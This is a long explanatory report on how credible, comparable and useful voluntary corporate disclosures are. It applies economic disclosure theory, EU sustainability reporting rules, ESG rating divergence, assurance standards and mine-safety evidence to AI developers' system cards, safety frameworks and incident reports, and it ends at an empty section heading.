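# Voluntary AI Safety and Social-Impact Disclosures by Companies: Credibility, Comparability and Use

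## What companies disclose about AI, and when a disclosure can be believed

Voluntary disclosure is information that a company publishes without a legal duty to do so, or whose content the company largely chooses even where the law requires some report. Companies in older industries have long published such information about pollution, workplace injuries and conditions in their suppliers' factories. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now disclose how their models did on tests for dangerous abilities, what went wrong after release, and what the companies would do if a later model turned out to be too risky. They write most of this themselves, in formats they choose, and few outsiders check it.

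Governments have begun to ask how far they should rely on voluntary disclosure. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested advice on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) responded with principles under the motto "trust but verify". It lists several areas where the public knows too little, including where developers get their training data, how they test a model before release and what happens to people once the model is in use.

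### Who writes what, and for whom

Five kinds of document carry most of what AI companies disclose.

| Document | What it is | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card (also model card or model report) | The document a developer publishes with a model, describing its evaluations, risks and safeguards | The developer's research and safety staff | Researchers, business customers, journalists, regulators |
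| Safety framework | A developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them | The developer's leadership and policy staff | Governments, outside testers, critics who want to hold the company to it |
| Incident report | An account of an AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm | The developer, the organisation that suffered the harm, or an outside investigator | Security teams, other developers, the press, officials |
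| Answers to a government questionnaire | Replies to questions that a government or a group of governments sets | The developer's policy staff | Officials, and the public where the answers are open |
| Securities filing | A report to investors under securities law; in the United States its "risk factors" section lists what could harm the business or the share price | Company lawyers and executives | Investors, analysts, the securities regulator |

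Securities filings are largely voluntary as disclosures about AI. The law requires a listed company to file, but the company's lawyers decide how much to write about AI and in what words. Questionnaires are also partly voluntary, since officials set the questions and the company decides how fully to answer them.

System cards and incident reports often rely on tests, and it matters who ran them. In a first-party evaluation, a developer tests its own model, while in a third-party evaluation an outside organisation does the testing. Below, "evaluator" means an outside organisation that tests models or reviews a developer's safety practices.

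### Credibility, comparability, use

A disclosure is credible to the extent that readers have reason to believe it. They may have reason because someone could check the claim, because faking it would take a lot of money or effort, or because the company would be penalized if it were false. None of these reasons depends on whether the company is honest. An honest developer that reports a score on a secret test, run on a model outsiders can't access, gives readers little reason to believe the score.

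Companies can make a report more credible by obtaining assurance, which is an independent party's stated conclusion on whether the report is reliable. Accountants distinguish between "reasonable" and "limited" assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assurer checks enough to state that the report is right. For limited assurance, the assurer checks less and usually states only that it found nothing to suggest the report is wrong. Readers who overlook the adjective can easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

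Comparability is separate from credibility. Two figures are comparable if they measure the same thing in the same way, whether they come from two companies or from one company in two years. If two developers each report that their model refused 98% of harmful requests, both may be telling the truth, but the figures are comparable only if the requests, the settings and the standard for a refusal were the same. Such comparisons are hard in AI because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, the field still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

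A disclosure can be true and still leave readers badly informed. Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones. Boilerplate is wording so general that it would fit almost any company, so readers learn nothing from it. An example is a warning that AI systems may sometimes produce harmful output.

A disclosure is used when someone with power over the company acts on it. That could be a customer who goes elsewhere, an investor who sells, a regulator who opens an inquiry or a court that awards damages.

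A company must first decide what is material, meaning what belongs in a report at all. Under financial materiality, it must disclose a matter if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under impact materiality, it must disclose a matter that is important to the people or the environment affected, regardless of its effect on the company's finances. Double materiality applies both tests. Suppose a developer's model helps a small public agency decide on disability benefits and gets many of the decisions wrong. The contract is a tiny part of the developer's accounts, so the financial test would probably not require disclosure. The impact test would, because claimants lost their income.

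### Why silence should be informative

According to a well-known argument in economics, set out in two 1981 papers, much of this worry is misplaced because a company with something to hide cannot gain by hiding it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows the quality of his goods and a buyer who does not. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but may not misreport them.

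Suppose that many developers have each run the same safety test. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows only its own. Buyers will pay 70 for a model they know scored 70. If they don't know a model's score, they pay the average of the scores it might have. Publishing costs nothing, and whatever a developer publishes is true.

If every developer stays silent, buyers pay 50, the average score, for any model. A developer with a score of 80 loses 30 by staying silent, so it publishes, as does every other developer above 50. Buyers infer that those still silent scored between 0 and 50, and pay only 25 for their models. Developers between 25 and 50 are then better off publishing too. The price of a silent developer's model falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and keeps falling towards zero, a process economists call unravelling.

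Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* applies the same argument to students who can choose whether to reveal their grades, and gives a short proof that only full disclosure is stable. Buyers pay those who stay silent a price based on the average quality of the silent group. If quality varies within that group, some members are better than average and would rather disclose.

Grossman reached the same conclusion without the intermediate steps. In his example, a seller has a box of 0 to 100 apples. If the seller says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same logic, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Because the buyer assumes the worst case consistent with each statement, the seller can do no better than to disclose everything.

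The unravelling result does not depend on competition. Grossman showed that it also holds for a monopolist with a new product, which would cover a developer whose model has no rival. Grossman also wanted to know what a law that compels disclosure adds to a law that only forbids lying, and if unravelling works, it adds nothing.

### When publishing costs something

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar, showed in 1983 how a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. The cost may include the expense of producing and verifying the information and the advantage rivals gain from reading it. For an AI developer, one could add the advantage attackers gain from a detailed account of a model's weak points.

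Let publishing cost 10, and keep everything else. A developer now publishes only if its score minus 10 is more than the price of silence. From a starting price of 50, everyone above 60 publishes. The rest average 30, so everyone above 40 publishes. The bar then drops to 30, to 25, to 22.5, in ever smaller steps, and it never gets below 20. To find the resting point directly, call the bar *T*. The silent developers lie between 0 and *T*, so buyers pay *T*/2 for their models, and a developer exactly at the bar must do equally well either way:

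$$T - 10 = \frac{T}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = 20.$$

A developer that scores 20 gets 10 whether it publishes (20 minus the cost of 10) or stays silent. A developer that scores 19 would get only 9 by publishing, so it stays silent. The worst fifth of the industry therefore discloses nothing, no matter how cleverly buyers interpret its silence.

If scores are spread evenly, the bar for publishing is twice the cost, and once the cost reaches 50 no company publishes. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises two of Verrecchia's results in general form. The bar rises with the cost, and it falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding a precise figure does the company more damage. A company can therefore leave a vague test out of its report with less damage than a precise one.

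Buyers lose nothing on average here, because they pay 10 for models that are worth 10 on average. But the average is the wrong measure for safety, since outsiders can't tell a model that scored 2 from one that scored 19. The developers would prefer to avoid this situation. Their average price is 50 whether they publish or not, yet four-fifths of them have each given up 10 to publish. Smith notes that a firm in this position would like to commit itself never to disclose, though society may still benefit from the disclosure if the firm's loss comes from rivals learning something.

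### When readers cannot tell whether there is anything to disclose

Companies may withhold information even when disclosing it would not help their rivals. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether a manager has the information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a later paper on the same problem, describes this as a second layer of uncertainty, since the listener is unsure both of the facts and of what the speaker knows about them.

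In a hypothetical market of 200 developers, half ran a safety test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the rest never ran it. Buyers cannot tell which developers ran the test. They have no reason to think untested models are worse than average, so they would value an untested model at 50.

If all 200 are silent the price is 50, and the tested developers above 50 publish. That leaves 100 untested developers who average 50 and 50 tested ones who average 25, and the price of silence drops to about 41.7. A few more developers publish, and then the process stops almost at once, because the untested half holds the average up. At the resting point the bar *T* equals the average quality of everyone who is silent, the 100 untested developers together with the *T* developers whose scores fall below the bar:

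$$T = \frac{100 \times 50 + T \times \frac{T}{2}}{100 + T}$$

Multiplying out gives *T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 41.4. So about 41 of the 100 developers that have a result withhold it, without lying or incurring a penalty. They make up less than a third of the silent group, so a reader who assumes that a silent developer has no result will usually be right.

The doubt can be much smaller than 50%. On the same scale, a 10% chance that the developer never ran the test puts the bar at 24, and even a 1% chance puts it at 9.

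Lowering the cost of publication does not reduce doubt about whether a developer has any results to report. A list of the tests a developer has run, even without the results, would greatly reduce that doubt, because it would distinguish developers with nothing to report from those withholding results. However, the model assumes that chance determines which developers have results. Real developers choose which tests to run, and one that fears a bad score can avoid running the test.

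Real disclosures contain many results, and Milgrom also analysed a version of this case. The salesman has several pieces of data, and the buyer can absorb only some of them. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, as many as the buyer can take in, and a sensible buyer assumes that each missing piece is no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if a developer has run twenty tests and shows five, the reader should assume that none of the other fifteen results is better than the weakest of the five. But this requires the reader to know that there were twenty tests. Milgrom acknowledged that his main result depends on a buyer who can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left to others the harder case, where the buyer cannot verify it.

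### The assumption that nobody lies

Verrecchia and Dye explain companies' silence differently, but both assume that whatever a company publishes is true. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, acknowledges that his results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. Smith suggests that an auditor, a certifier or the threat of a lawsuit could ensure that disclosures are true. Grossman defends the assumption more neatly, arguing that where checking is free, an honest seller will guarantee his statements, and buyers can treat anyone who offers no guarantee as if he had said nothing.

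This argument fails if nobody can check a score, because a developer with a 10 can then claim a 90 as easily as a developer with a 90 can. Buyers learn to ignore all such claims and pay 50 for everything, so the good developers cannot set themselves apart. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that can be sent without expense or penalty and that nobody can verify. In the standard model, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, such a message can still carry some information if the two sides want partly the same thing. For example, a developer that would itself suffer from a customer's mistake has a reason to warn the customer honestly, but readers know that a developer that only wants to look as safe as possible has no such reason.

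A vague disclosure can have the same effect as disclosing nothing. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient cannot test that claim, mainly because the doctor has not said what "best" means. Readers cannot test a company's claim that a model is "our most thoroughly tested model yet" for the same reason, since the company has not said what "thoroughly tested" means.

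Grossman also proposed warranties as a solution for goods whose quality is hard to verify. A buyer cannot easily inspect how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does. Buyers will distrust a seller who promises less than full cover. This result is hard to apply to AI because it assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, while harm from an AI model often depends on what its user was trying to do.

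Disclosure also depends on the audience responding to it. Milgrom's game has another outcome in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman, knowing this, reports nothing useful. Milgrom set it aside as unnatural because a buyer who ignores precise information is acting against his own interest. That reasoning is fair for someone buying a car but less obviously so for AI safety, where the person who might be harmed is often not the person who pays, and a worried reader may have no way to penalize a company for staying silent.

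The example with scores from 0 to 100 assumed that the scores were true, that they all came from the same test, and that buyers paid according to them. An actual disclosure by an AI company has to be examined on each of these points. The first is whether readers can believe it, and what check, cost or penalty gives them reason to. The second is whether they can learn something by comparing it with another company's disclosure, or with the same company's from last year. The third is whether anyone with power over the company acts on it.

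## Sustainability reports: standards, ratings and assurance

Sustainability reports describe companies' environmental and social effects. Over the past thirty years, common standards for these reports have emerged, rating agencies have started turning them into scores, accountants have started checking them, and the European Union (EU) has passed a law requiring them. AI disclosures have little of this so far, so sustainability reports are a useful guide to how much standards, scores and outside checks help.

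### From voluntary guidelines to EU law

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a non-profit started in 1997, published the first widely used sustainability reporting guidelines in 2000. It asks companies to report their effects on people and the environment, which is the impact test of materiality. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), an American non-profit started in 2011, wrote its standards for investors. Each industry has its own standard, which lists the topics most likely to affect a company's finances.

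The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015. In 2017 the TCFD, which dealt only with climate, recommended that companies report under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. A company could declare its support for these recommendations without reporting everything in them.

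By then a company could follow GRI, SASB, the TCFD, several of them or none. The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting rules apply in most large economies outside the United States, tried to standardize this reporting. *Fine-tuning ClimateBert transformer with ClimaText for the disclosure analysis* (2023) reports that the foundation announced an International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in November 2021 to provide a global baseline for such reports. The ISSB took over SASB's standards and built on the TCFD's recommendations. In 2023 it issued IFRS S1, on sustainability risks in general, and IFRS S2, on climate. Both use the financial test of materiality, and neither binds a company unless a government adopts it.

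The EU went further. Its Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014 required large public-interest companies to report on the basis of double materiality. But according to Nahrstedt's *Double Materiality in Practice* (2026), the directive defined materiality poorly, and member states put it into national law in different ways. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), in force since January 2023, replaced it and introduced a common set of European Sustainability Reporting Standards. Ten of these cover particular topics: five environmental, four social and one on business conduct. According to *Glitter or Gold?* (2023), the CSRD was due to expand reporting from about 12,000 companies to 50,000.

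Most of that expansion will not happen. Political pressure led the EU to start revising the CSRD before any company had published a report under it. The EU first postponed the start date for further companies, then passed the Omnibus I Directive, which took effect on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Omnibus I Directive amending CSRD and CSDDD entered into force* (2026). An EU company now has to report only if it has more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* explains that the earlier rule covered listed companies and any large company that met two of three criteria: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees. Nahrstedt estimates that about 80% of the companies previously covered are now exempt.

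Since a company must exceed both new thresholds, a low headcount alone can exempt it. A stand-alone AI developer in the EU with €2 billion in sales and 900 employees would not have to report.

Companies still covered will also have less to report. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* lists wider rights to withhold information, and the European Commission had until 18 September 2026 to adopt simpler reporting standards. Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) notes that member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the changes into national law. National law had already made coverage uneven. For financial years ending in 2025, the accounting firm EY (2026) counts 22 countries in the European Economic Area that made the reports mandatory, though many companies elsewhere used the standards voluntarily.

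### What companies choose to report under the CSRD

A company that must report under the CSRD still decides much of what goes into the report. It carries out a double materiality assessment and can leave out any of the ten topics under which it finds nothing material. It has to explain the omission only if the topic is climate change.

Nahrstedt read the reports of 241 large listed companies for 2024 and recorded which topics each had judged material. All but one included climate change, and all but one included their own workforce. Only 42.5% included biodiversity, and 37.9% included the communities affected by their operations.

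Some of this variation reflects real differences between businesses. Only one of 23 information technology companies judged biodiversity material, which is unsurprising for firms that mostly write software. Banks and insurers were 51.7 percentage points less likely than the whole sample to include resource use, which is harder to interpret. A bank's own offices produce little waste, but the factories it lends to may produce a great deal, and Nahrstedt notes that the standards lack sector guidance on how a financial company should count such effects. The Omnibus I Directive has since dropped the plan for sector standards.

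The topic closest to AI safety is "consumers and end-users", where companies would most naturally report harm to users of an AI product. Eight of the 23 information technology companies judged this topic not material.

Nahrstedt could compare 202 of the companies with their own reports for 2025. The average number of topics a company judged material fell by only 0.7%. The share of companies that judged pollution material fell by 4.5 percentage points, the largest drop for any topic. Companies may have become more selective with practice, copied their competitors, or anticipated the lighter rules, but Nahrstedt's data cannot separate these explanations.

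The share of companies that reported material financial risks or opportunities fell for almost every topic, while the share that reported material negative impacts hardly moved overall. Nahrstedt suggests that a negative impact is harder to dismiss once someone has traced it to the company, whereas a financial risk is a matter of judgement. Among industrial companies, the share reporting financial risks from resource use fell by 13.8 percentage points, yet the topics they covered remained broadly the same. This is because a topic stays in the report as long as the company identifies one material negative impact. Under a purely financial test, some of these companies could have left resource use out of their reports.

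Two companies can both judge a topic material after very different amounts of work, and Nahrstedt's yes-or-no coding records the same result for both. Some companies may also have subtracted the benefit of their countermeasures before deciding whether an impact was material, although under the standards they should assess the impact first and describe the countermeasures afterwards. Differences between two companies' lists of topics may therefore reflect differences in how they did the assessment.

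Other readers of the first reports were more positive. Frank Bold's *Research sheds light onto companies' first year sustainability disclosures*, which covers 100 large European companies, concludes that the CSRD has moved reporting beyond box-ticking. Of these companies, 73% reported targets for cutting emissions and 54% outlined a plan for moving to a low-carbon economy. But a plan is an activity, not an outcome such as the company's emissions. George Serafeim, an accounting scholar, makes this distinction in *ESG*, an essay for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, and adds that most reporting has historically concerned activities.

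### Six ratings of the same company

Few investors have time to read hundreds of sustainability reports, so many buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from agencies that rate companies using information from the companies and other sources. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six agencies (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) gave the same 924 companies in 2014.

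The average correlation between two agencies' scores was 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A company in Sustainalytics's top tenth could be below average according to another agency. Credit ratings, by contrast, correlate at 0.99, partly because credit agencies all estimate the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default.

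Berg and his co-authors divided the disagreement into three parts. Agencies may include different topics (scope), use different indicators for the same topic (measurement), or give different importance to each topic (weight). In the invented example below, two agencies score a mining company from 0 to 10, and each source of disagreement produces the same pair of scores.

| Source of disagreement | Rater A | Rater B |
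|---|---|---|
| Scope: only B counts lobbying | Labour 8, water 6. Average: 7 | Labour 8, water 6, lobbying 1. Average: 5 |
| Measurement: A judges labour practices by staff turnover, B by court cases | Labour 8, water 6. Average: 7 | Labour 4, water 6. Average: 5 |
| Weight: A cares more about labour, B about water | Labour 8 (weight ¾), water 4 (weight ¼). Total: 7 | Labour 8 (weight ¼), water 4 (weight ¾). Total: 5 |

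An investor who sees only the 7 and the 5 cannot tell which of these has happened. In real ratings all of them happen at once, and the agencies organise their work in incompatible ways. For example, Refinitiv used 282 indicators and Moody's ESG used 38.

To separate the parts, the researchers sorted all 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, corruption and product safety, and calculated each agency's score for each company in every category. They then estimated the weight each agency in effect gave each category. A weighted sum of the category scores reproduced 79% to 99% of the variation in the agencies' ratings, so the estimates were fairly good.

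For each pair of agencies, the scope part of the disagreement comes from categories that only one of them covers. The measurement part comes from different scores in the categories both cover, and is isolated by applying the same weights to both agencies. The weight part is the remainder. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

The split depends somewhat on the method. Under an alternative calculation, scope was as important as measurement, though weight remained minor. The split also varies between pairs of ratings. Between KLD and MSCI, scope accounted for 81% and measurement for only 17%, probably because MSCI owns KLD and the two ratings draw on similar data.

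Differences in weights explain only a small share of the disagreement between rating agencies. Weights would be the easiest thing to fix, but two agencies that agreed on them would still disagree about most companies. They could agree on scope only by dropping the topics that one of them ignores. Differences in measurement are harder to resolve, and agencies disagree even about facts that anyone can look up. The correlation between their assessments of whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people was only 0.59.

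Some of the measurement problem seems to come from how agencies work. An agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in others, and this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suggest that analysts may specialise in companies rather than topics, so that an analyst's general opinion of a company affects every score.

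### More disclosure, more disagreement

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2019) found that greater disclosure led raters to disagree more about a company, not less. A simple comparison of companies could mislead here, because a large and complicated company may both publish more and be harder to rate. But Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), describing the tests under the same title, report that the finding held when they compared each company with itself over time. It also held when they used laws that made disclosure mandatory at different dates, where the extra disclosure was not the company's choice.

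*ESG Reporting Divergence* summarises the explanation that raters have to interpret what companies publish, and more material gives them more to interpret differently. Suppose a company has published nothing about workplace injuries, and every agency gives it the same low default score. The company then reports 40 injuries. One agency compares this with 60 the year before and raises the score. Another compares it with a competitor's 25 and leaves the score low. The agencies now disagree, although they know more than before. Agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that they have the facts, and more disagreement after a disclosure does not prove that the disclosure was useless.

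Common reporting standards should reduce some of the disagreement among raters, since those who start from the same well-defined figures have less room to differ. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon saw potential benefits in harmonising what companies disclose. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed standardising the ratings themselves, arguing that it would make an imperfect measure permanent, let companies manipulate their scores and remove the incentive to find a better measure.

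### Supporting a standard without following it

Comparable reports may still not be credible. *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (Bingler, Kraus and Leippold, 2022) used ClimateBERT, a language model trained for the study, to analyse climate disclosures by companies that had declared support for the TCFD. It concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk. Many companies rearranged information they already published to fit the TCFD's headings, and reported mainly under the headings where they had to reveal least.

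Readers can easily miss this kind of selective disclosure, because they have to know what the TCFD recommends to notice the gaps. A section called "TCFD disclosures" makes a report look as though it follows a standard, and every sentence in the section may be true.

In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, the same group (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) later analysed the wording of climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index of large listed firms. They measured cheap talk by comparing precise commitments with imprecise ones. "We will cut emissions from our plants by 40% by 2030" would be precise, and "we are committed to a low-carbon future" would not. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, the measure rose by nearly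 80% over the period and was higher among companies that had joined voluntary schemes such as the TCFD.

Joining the TCFD may not have made companies vaguer, since those that already talked a lot about climate in general terms may have been the most likely to join. A measure of wording also cannot detect a precise commitment that a company does not intend to keep. Still, if supporters' commitments are vaguer than other companies', a reader has little reason to take support for the TCFD as a sign of credible reporting. Declaring support took almost no effort, and the TCFD did not penalize companies that did not follow its recommendations.

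*Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019, revised 2021) is a literature review that considers what would happen if American companies were legally required to report on corporate social responsibility (CSR). According to ECGI's *Adoption of CSR and Sustainability Reporting Standards*, the review starts from the problem that companies without common standards report such different things that readers struggle to use or compare them. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, which has the same title as the review, mandatory reporting can give investors the verifiable and comparable information they complain of lacking, and narrow the gap between what managers and investors know.

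This answers part of the unravelling argument that a law compelling disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. In that argument, buyers already understand what a score of 70 means. Readers of sustainability reports often don't understand the figures, because each company has defined its own. A mandate can at least impose common definitions, though it does less to make the reports credible. When Christensen, Hail and Leuz sent their review to the US securities regulator, they pointed out that reporting standards are difficult to enforce and assure, as well as to write.

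### What an assurer checks

Most assurers of sustainability reports have worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking almost anything other than past financial statements. The company and the assurer first agree on which parts of the report to check, which criteria to use, and whether the assurance will be limited or reasonable. The assurer then works out where errors are most likely, gathers evidence, asks the company to correct mistakes and writes a conclusion.

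If a company reports the total carbon emissions of 40 factories, an assurer providing limited assurance might interview the staff who compile the figure and ask whether it has moved in line with production. If nothing looks odd, the assurer can stop there. For reasonable assurance, the assurer would also test the company's controls, visit some factories, and trace the figures back to fuel bills and meter readings.

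ISSA 5000, which international standard-setters issued in 2024, deals specifically with sustainability reports. It keeps the two levels of assurance but gives more guidance on common sources of difficulty in these reports, such as forecasts, figures from suppliers, and how a company decided which topics were material. Assurers outside the accounting profession can use it too. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

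Neither standard can make a vague report precise. An assurer can check whether emissions fell by 12%, but has almost nothing to check in a statement that the company cares about its neighbours. A company that buys assurance voluntarily can also choose which parts of its report are checked, and may include its emissions data but leave out its injury data. A reader who sees an assurance statement at the back of the report may not notice which parts it covers.

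The early market for assurance was voluntary and varied. *An Examination of Worldwide Assured Sustainability Reporting* (Mock, Strohm and Swartz, 2007) studied 130 organisations that issued assured reports between 2002 and 2004. More than half of the reports came from the EU, and firms outside the "Big Four" accounting networks assured over 60% of them. The CSRD now requires every company in scope to obtain assurance, but only limited assurance. Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published* reports that the directive abandoned the planned move to reasonable assurance. A company that wants this stronger form therefore has to buy it voluntarily.

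There is less evidence than one might expect that assurance makes reports better. Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua (2009), in *Assurance on sustainability reports*, studied 2,113 companies in 31 countries that produced reports between 2002 and 2004. Companies with more need to make their reports credible and build their reputation were more likely to buy assurance. This shows what managers expected from assurance, but not whether the assured reports contained fewer errors or whether investors believed them more.

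Managers also seem to consider reputation when choosing an assurer. *Causes and Consequences of Choosing Different Assurance Providers* (Perego, 2009) found that, in a sample of 136 companies, those in countries with weaker governance were more likely to choose a Big Four firm. A plausible explanation is that a well-known name is worth more where readers trust local institutions less.

The effect of assurance is hard to isolate when companies choose whether to obtain it. A company with good data has little to lose from assurance, so assured reports might be better even if assurers never corrected a figure. The CSRD makes assurance mandatory for companies in scope, but this leaves researchers without comparable unassured companies.

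Readers may also not understand how much assurance a report provides. While standard-setters were revising ISAE 3000, *Assurance of sustainability reports* (Simnett, 2012) suggested research on how changes to an assurance report would affect the level of assurance that a limited-assurance report conveys.

### Whether investors act on the reports

Many investors say they use sustainability information. By 2020, 3,038 of them, with more than $100 trillion in combined assets, had signed a commitment to take ESG information into account, according to Berg and colleagues. However, signing is itself voluntary and requires little of investors.

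A June 2026 survey by the German asset manager Union Investment suggests that investors value ESG information more than sustainability reports. It covered 130 institutional investors with about €1.7 trillion in assets. Ad Hoc News reports that 85% said they included ESG criteria in their investment process, but only 68% saw long-term value in sustainability reporting. At least 17% therefore said they used ESG criteria but did not see long-term value in the reporting. The answers are self-reported, and none shows that a report changed a decision to buy or sell.

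Fund flows are better evidence because they show what people did with their money. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon cite earlier research showing that funds that invest according to ESG ratings have attracted sizeable inflows. *ESG Reporting Divergence* found that ESG funds tend to put more money into companies with higher ratings. But this link was weaker where companies differed more in what they reported, and ratings also diverged more in those cases. Poor comparability thus seems to make fund managers use the information less.

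The evidence from share prices is more mixed. Nahrstedt cites research by Grewal, Hauptmann and Serafeim (2021), which found that sustainability information was more relevant to share prices when it concerned the topics SASB lists as financially material for the industry. Khan, Serafeim and Yoon (2016) found that companies that did well on those topics later outperformed those that did badly. People often cite this second result as a reason for investors to use sustainability data. It also suggests that many investors had not been using it, because if the market had priced in the information at once, later returns should not have differed. Good management might also explain both the better sustainability record and the better returns.

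Rating agencies disagree, and if each agency's score is partly noise, a real link between sustainability and returns will look weaker than it is. Berg, Jay and colleagues argue that the scores still contain a signal, especially for stock returns.

All of this evidence concerns investors who want to make money, and they have little reason to act on harms that cost the company nothing. The CSRD requires companies to disclose these harms too, but someone other than an ordinary investor will usually have to use the information.

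The reports are also hard to use. In Nahrstedt's sample, the median report for 2025 was 100 pages long. He applied a standard readability formula to the 161 companies with English reports in both years, and the average score corresponded to about 21 years of formal education. Müller warns in *CSRD-reporting* that companies' freedom in judging materiality may make reports less comparable for investors. Nahrstedt adds that each topic a company drops leaves investors with less data, regardless of how the law changes.

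When ratings disagree, companies also have less reason to improve. Suppose the mining company from the earlier example settles its labour disputes and the court cases stop. Rater B raises its score, but rater A, which looks only at staff turnover, does not. Investors who buy their data from A see no improvement, and the company gets less in return for what it spent. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also warn that a chief executive whose pay is tied to one agency's rating can raise that rating while neglecting matters that the agency doesn't measure.

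## Mine safety, toxic releases and restaurant grades: did disclosure change behaviour?

Mine-safety records, figures for toxic chemical releases and hygiene grades in restaurant windows give better evidence than sustainability reports on whether disclosure changes what companies do. Sustainability reports cover dozens of topics at once, and companies with good results may report more. The other three are narrower, and researchers have studied them closely. Governments required all three, so they were not voluntary, but this makes their effects easier to study. Because a law sets who must publish and from when, researchers can compare the companies it covers with similar ones it leaves out.

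### Safety records that were already public

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia then added a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank bill, which was mainly about banks. The section requires companies that own a US mine and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to list each mine's serious safety citations (inspectors' written notices of violations), proposed fines and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector orders miners out of an area because they are in imminent danger, a US company must also announce this to investors within four business days.

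The section has no materiality threshold. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, listed 47 serious citations at one underground coal mine for 2014, although they could hardly affect the value of such a large conglomerate.

All of this information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had published violations and injuries on its website since 2000 and usually posted inspection results within a day. Any effect the law had came from showing the same records in a different place.

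Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, found that mandated disclosure changed behaviour. An earlier version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), gives the fullest account of their method. They compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not, from 2002 to 2013. The citation analysis covered 2,726 mines in the first group and 23,533 in the second.

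The researchers measured how each group changed after the law took effect and subtracted one change from the other. If injuries had fallen by 10% at the other mines and by 25% at the covered ones, they would have attributed only the 15-percentage-point difference to the law. They also compared each mine with its own past, so lasting differences between mines, such as the greater danger of coal mining, could not distort the result.

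Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, and injuries per hour worked fell by about 13%. The injury figure includes only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week, because managers would find those hard to hide.

Leniency by inspectors is unlikely to explain the whole fall in citations, although they might have gone easier on companies that now had more to lose. They would probably have done this by downgrading serious violations to minor ones, which companies did not have to report to investors, but minor citations fell too.

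The two groups also differ in ownership, which is a harder problem. Most companies that file with the SEC are publicly traded, and they may have reacted differently from other mine owners to the outrage after Upper Big Branch. Christensen and colleagues checked this against an earlier disaster, the 2006 explosion at the Sago mine, which led to a safety law that applied to every mine. The two groups responded to that law in much the same way. The listed companies also did not start selling their most dangerous mines to private owners more often. Such sales would have improved the companies' records without protecting any miners.

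Gilje and Wittry found in *Is Public Equity Deadly?* that safety at coal mines deteriorates sharply under publicly listed owners, mainly at the mines where productivity rises most. They also found signs that this happens partly because shareholders lack information. If so, the mine-safety rule may have worked partly because it gave shareholders in listed companies safety information they were especially likely to lack.

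The safety improvement came with a fall in productivity: at coal mines, the only ones with usable production data, output per hour worked fell by 7.1% relative to mines outside the rule. Based on Christensen and colleagues' assumptions about wages and prices, labour costs are roughly 12.5% of a coal mine's revenue, so the loss was worth about 0.9% of revenue. Some summaries, including Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, give 0.9% as the fall in productivity, which greatly understates it. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that the rule was worthwhile overall, because they had no objective way to weigh injuries against output.

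### Why a new place for old data could matter

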